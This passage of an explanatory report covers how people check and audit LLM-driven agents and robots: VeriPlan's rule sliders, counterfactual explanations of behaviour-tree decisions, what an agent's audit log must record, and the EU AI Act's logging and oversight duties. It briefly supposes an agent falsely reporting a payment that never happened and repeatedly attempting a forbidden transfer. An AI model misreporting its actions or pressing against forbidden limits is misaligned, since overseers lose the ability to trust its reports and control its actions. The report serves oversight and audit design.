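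A later translation step might have repaired this formula. The translation back into English is meant to expose such errors, but a language model does that translation too, and it may describe the intended rule instead of the actual formula. Showing the user two short plans, one that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, would be a more direct test. The user would easily notice an idle robot in the first plan.

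The sliders raise a similar problem. VeriPlan checks each plan against a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower setting is less likely to be in the sample. One participant set the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor to 70%, hoping to negotiate a compromise, but this only made the checker more likely to skip the rule. Four participants said they did not know what a given percentage would do.

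### Asking a behaviour tree why

After something has gone wrong, people usually want to know why the agent did one thing and not another. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that answers such questions by calculating what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. In one example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which the user repeats a sequence of symbols. After a wrong answer the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The system replies, in effect, that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated it.

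The program saves a snapshot of the tree and the state of the world as the robot works. It builds a causal graph from the tree's structure and a description of what each leaf reads and changes. It then changes one value in the graph at a time, recomputes everything that depends on it, and keeps the changes that would have led to the other outcome.

The same method could explain part of the bill errand. Suppose the bill is $260 and the limit is $100. The tree asks the user for approval because half of $260 is above the limit, and the program could report that it would have paid without asking if the total had been $200 or less. The method couldn't explain why the model read $260 in the friend's message, because it assumes that every leaf always gives the same output for the same input and that the program can recompute that output. If the message also mentioned a $20 taxi, a record would show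 that the model returned $260 instead of $280, but not why.

To test the program, Love and colleagues ran a tree, changed one starting value, ran the tree again and asked the program about the first difference in behaviour. The program passed if its list of causes included the changed value. It passed all 687 tests with randomly generated trees and all 196 with the memory exercise, whose tree has 33 nodes. Two language models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received the same information and named the right cause in 6% to 53% of their explanations. The smaller model often cited variables that did not exist.

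The description of the world followed the same rules as the simulator, so the perfect score shows that the search works when the description is right. A real user's frustration doesn't follow known rules. The answers could also be too long to help. For the memory exercise, the program gave about ten explanations per question on average and as many as 37. Language models stronger than these two would probably do better, though Love and colleagues expect invented causes to remain a problem.

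No people took part in this evaluation, so it does not show whether a caregiver would understand the answers. Love and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which people found explanations from a language model less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

The evidence from people is strongest on control, where He and colleagues compared results with and without editing and approval. Their question about trust is the closest to a test of readability, but participants did not have to predict the agent's next action. On auditability, Love and colleagues measured only how accurate the explanations were, not whether an auditor could find a fault.

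Other papers often assert these properties without testing them. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez et al., 2025) lists success, latency and robustness as its evaluation criteria and reports an accuracy of about 94%, but none of these results shows whether anyone could interpret the robot's behaviour. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* (Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos, 2025) reviews nine earlier surveys of the field and finds that none proposed robust measures such as comprehensive audit logs or human oversight.

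### What a log has to hold

A log of the conversation is not enough for an audit, since the agent may have reported a payment that never happened. The harness has to record each call itself, and only the harness should be able to write to the log, as in Marron's payment specification. For the payment of half of an $84 bill, an entry would need the following:

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can't settle without it |
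|---|---|---|
| Version of the specification and the plan | Payment rules 14, bill tree 3 | Whether the call was allowed at the time, if the rules have changed since |
| The proposed call, exactly as the model wrote it | Transfer $42 from `acct-1017` to `acct-3310` | Whether the model or the harness introduced a wrong value |
| Source of each value | Total from the friend's message, account from the contacts | Whether the model invented the account |
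| Result of each check | Limit of $100 passed, payee lookup passed | Whether a check ran, or broke and let the call through |
| Approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed to this payment or to a different one |
| State before and after | Balance of $310, then $268 | Whether the money moved, and how often |

Suppose the friend reports receiving $84. The log might contain two entries from the same `TRANSFER` node, with the balance falling from $310 to $268 and then to $226. If the second entry records that the condition `bill paid?` had just returned failure, the likely cause is a bank statement that did not yet include the first transfer. Without the state and the check result, the auditor would know only that the agent had paid twice.

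The harness should log refused calls too. Otherwise nobody can see that an agent tried the same forbidden transfer 40 times, or that a badly written rule blocked 40 legitimate ones. For a leaf that calls a language model, the log should include the model's version, its full input and its output. An auditor can then rerun the call with one detail changed, which gives some evidence of what influenced the answer, though the model may answer differently even when the input is the same.

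Recording everything can take a lot of storage. A robot whose behaviour tree ticks ten times a second would produce 36,000 snapshots an hour, so it makes sense to store only the values that have changed since the last tick. Payment logs also contain account numbers and private messages, so the operator has to limit who can read them.

An approval in the log shows only that somebody pressed a button, so the log is more informative if it also records the exact text the person saw and how long they took. Someone who approves a 40-line plan after one second has not read it. An operator could measure reviewers' attention by occasionally showing them plans with known flaws, in a mode where nothing can run, and counting how many they reject.

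### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for two groups of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The first, listed in Annex III, includes systems for recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure. The second consists of products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be in the first group, while one that splits restaurant bills would probably be in neither.

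The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the aai-institute's *Record Keeping* guide explains that the developer must decide what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

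Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's page on the article, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

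Neither article requires an explicit plan. A freely acting agent with good logs and a working stop button might comply, while a behaviour tree without logs would not. The duty on automation bias may be the hardest to meet in substance. Most participants in the study by He and colleagues trusted the flawed plans, even though they could see them and had completed a tutorial. An on-screen warning would be easy to add, but there is little reason to think it would change this.

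Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the articles to these dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

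According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amending law, the AI Act's full high-risk rules no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery. Instead, the Commission has to write those requirements, including the ones on logging and oversight, into the EU's machinery regulation.
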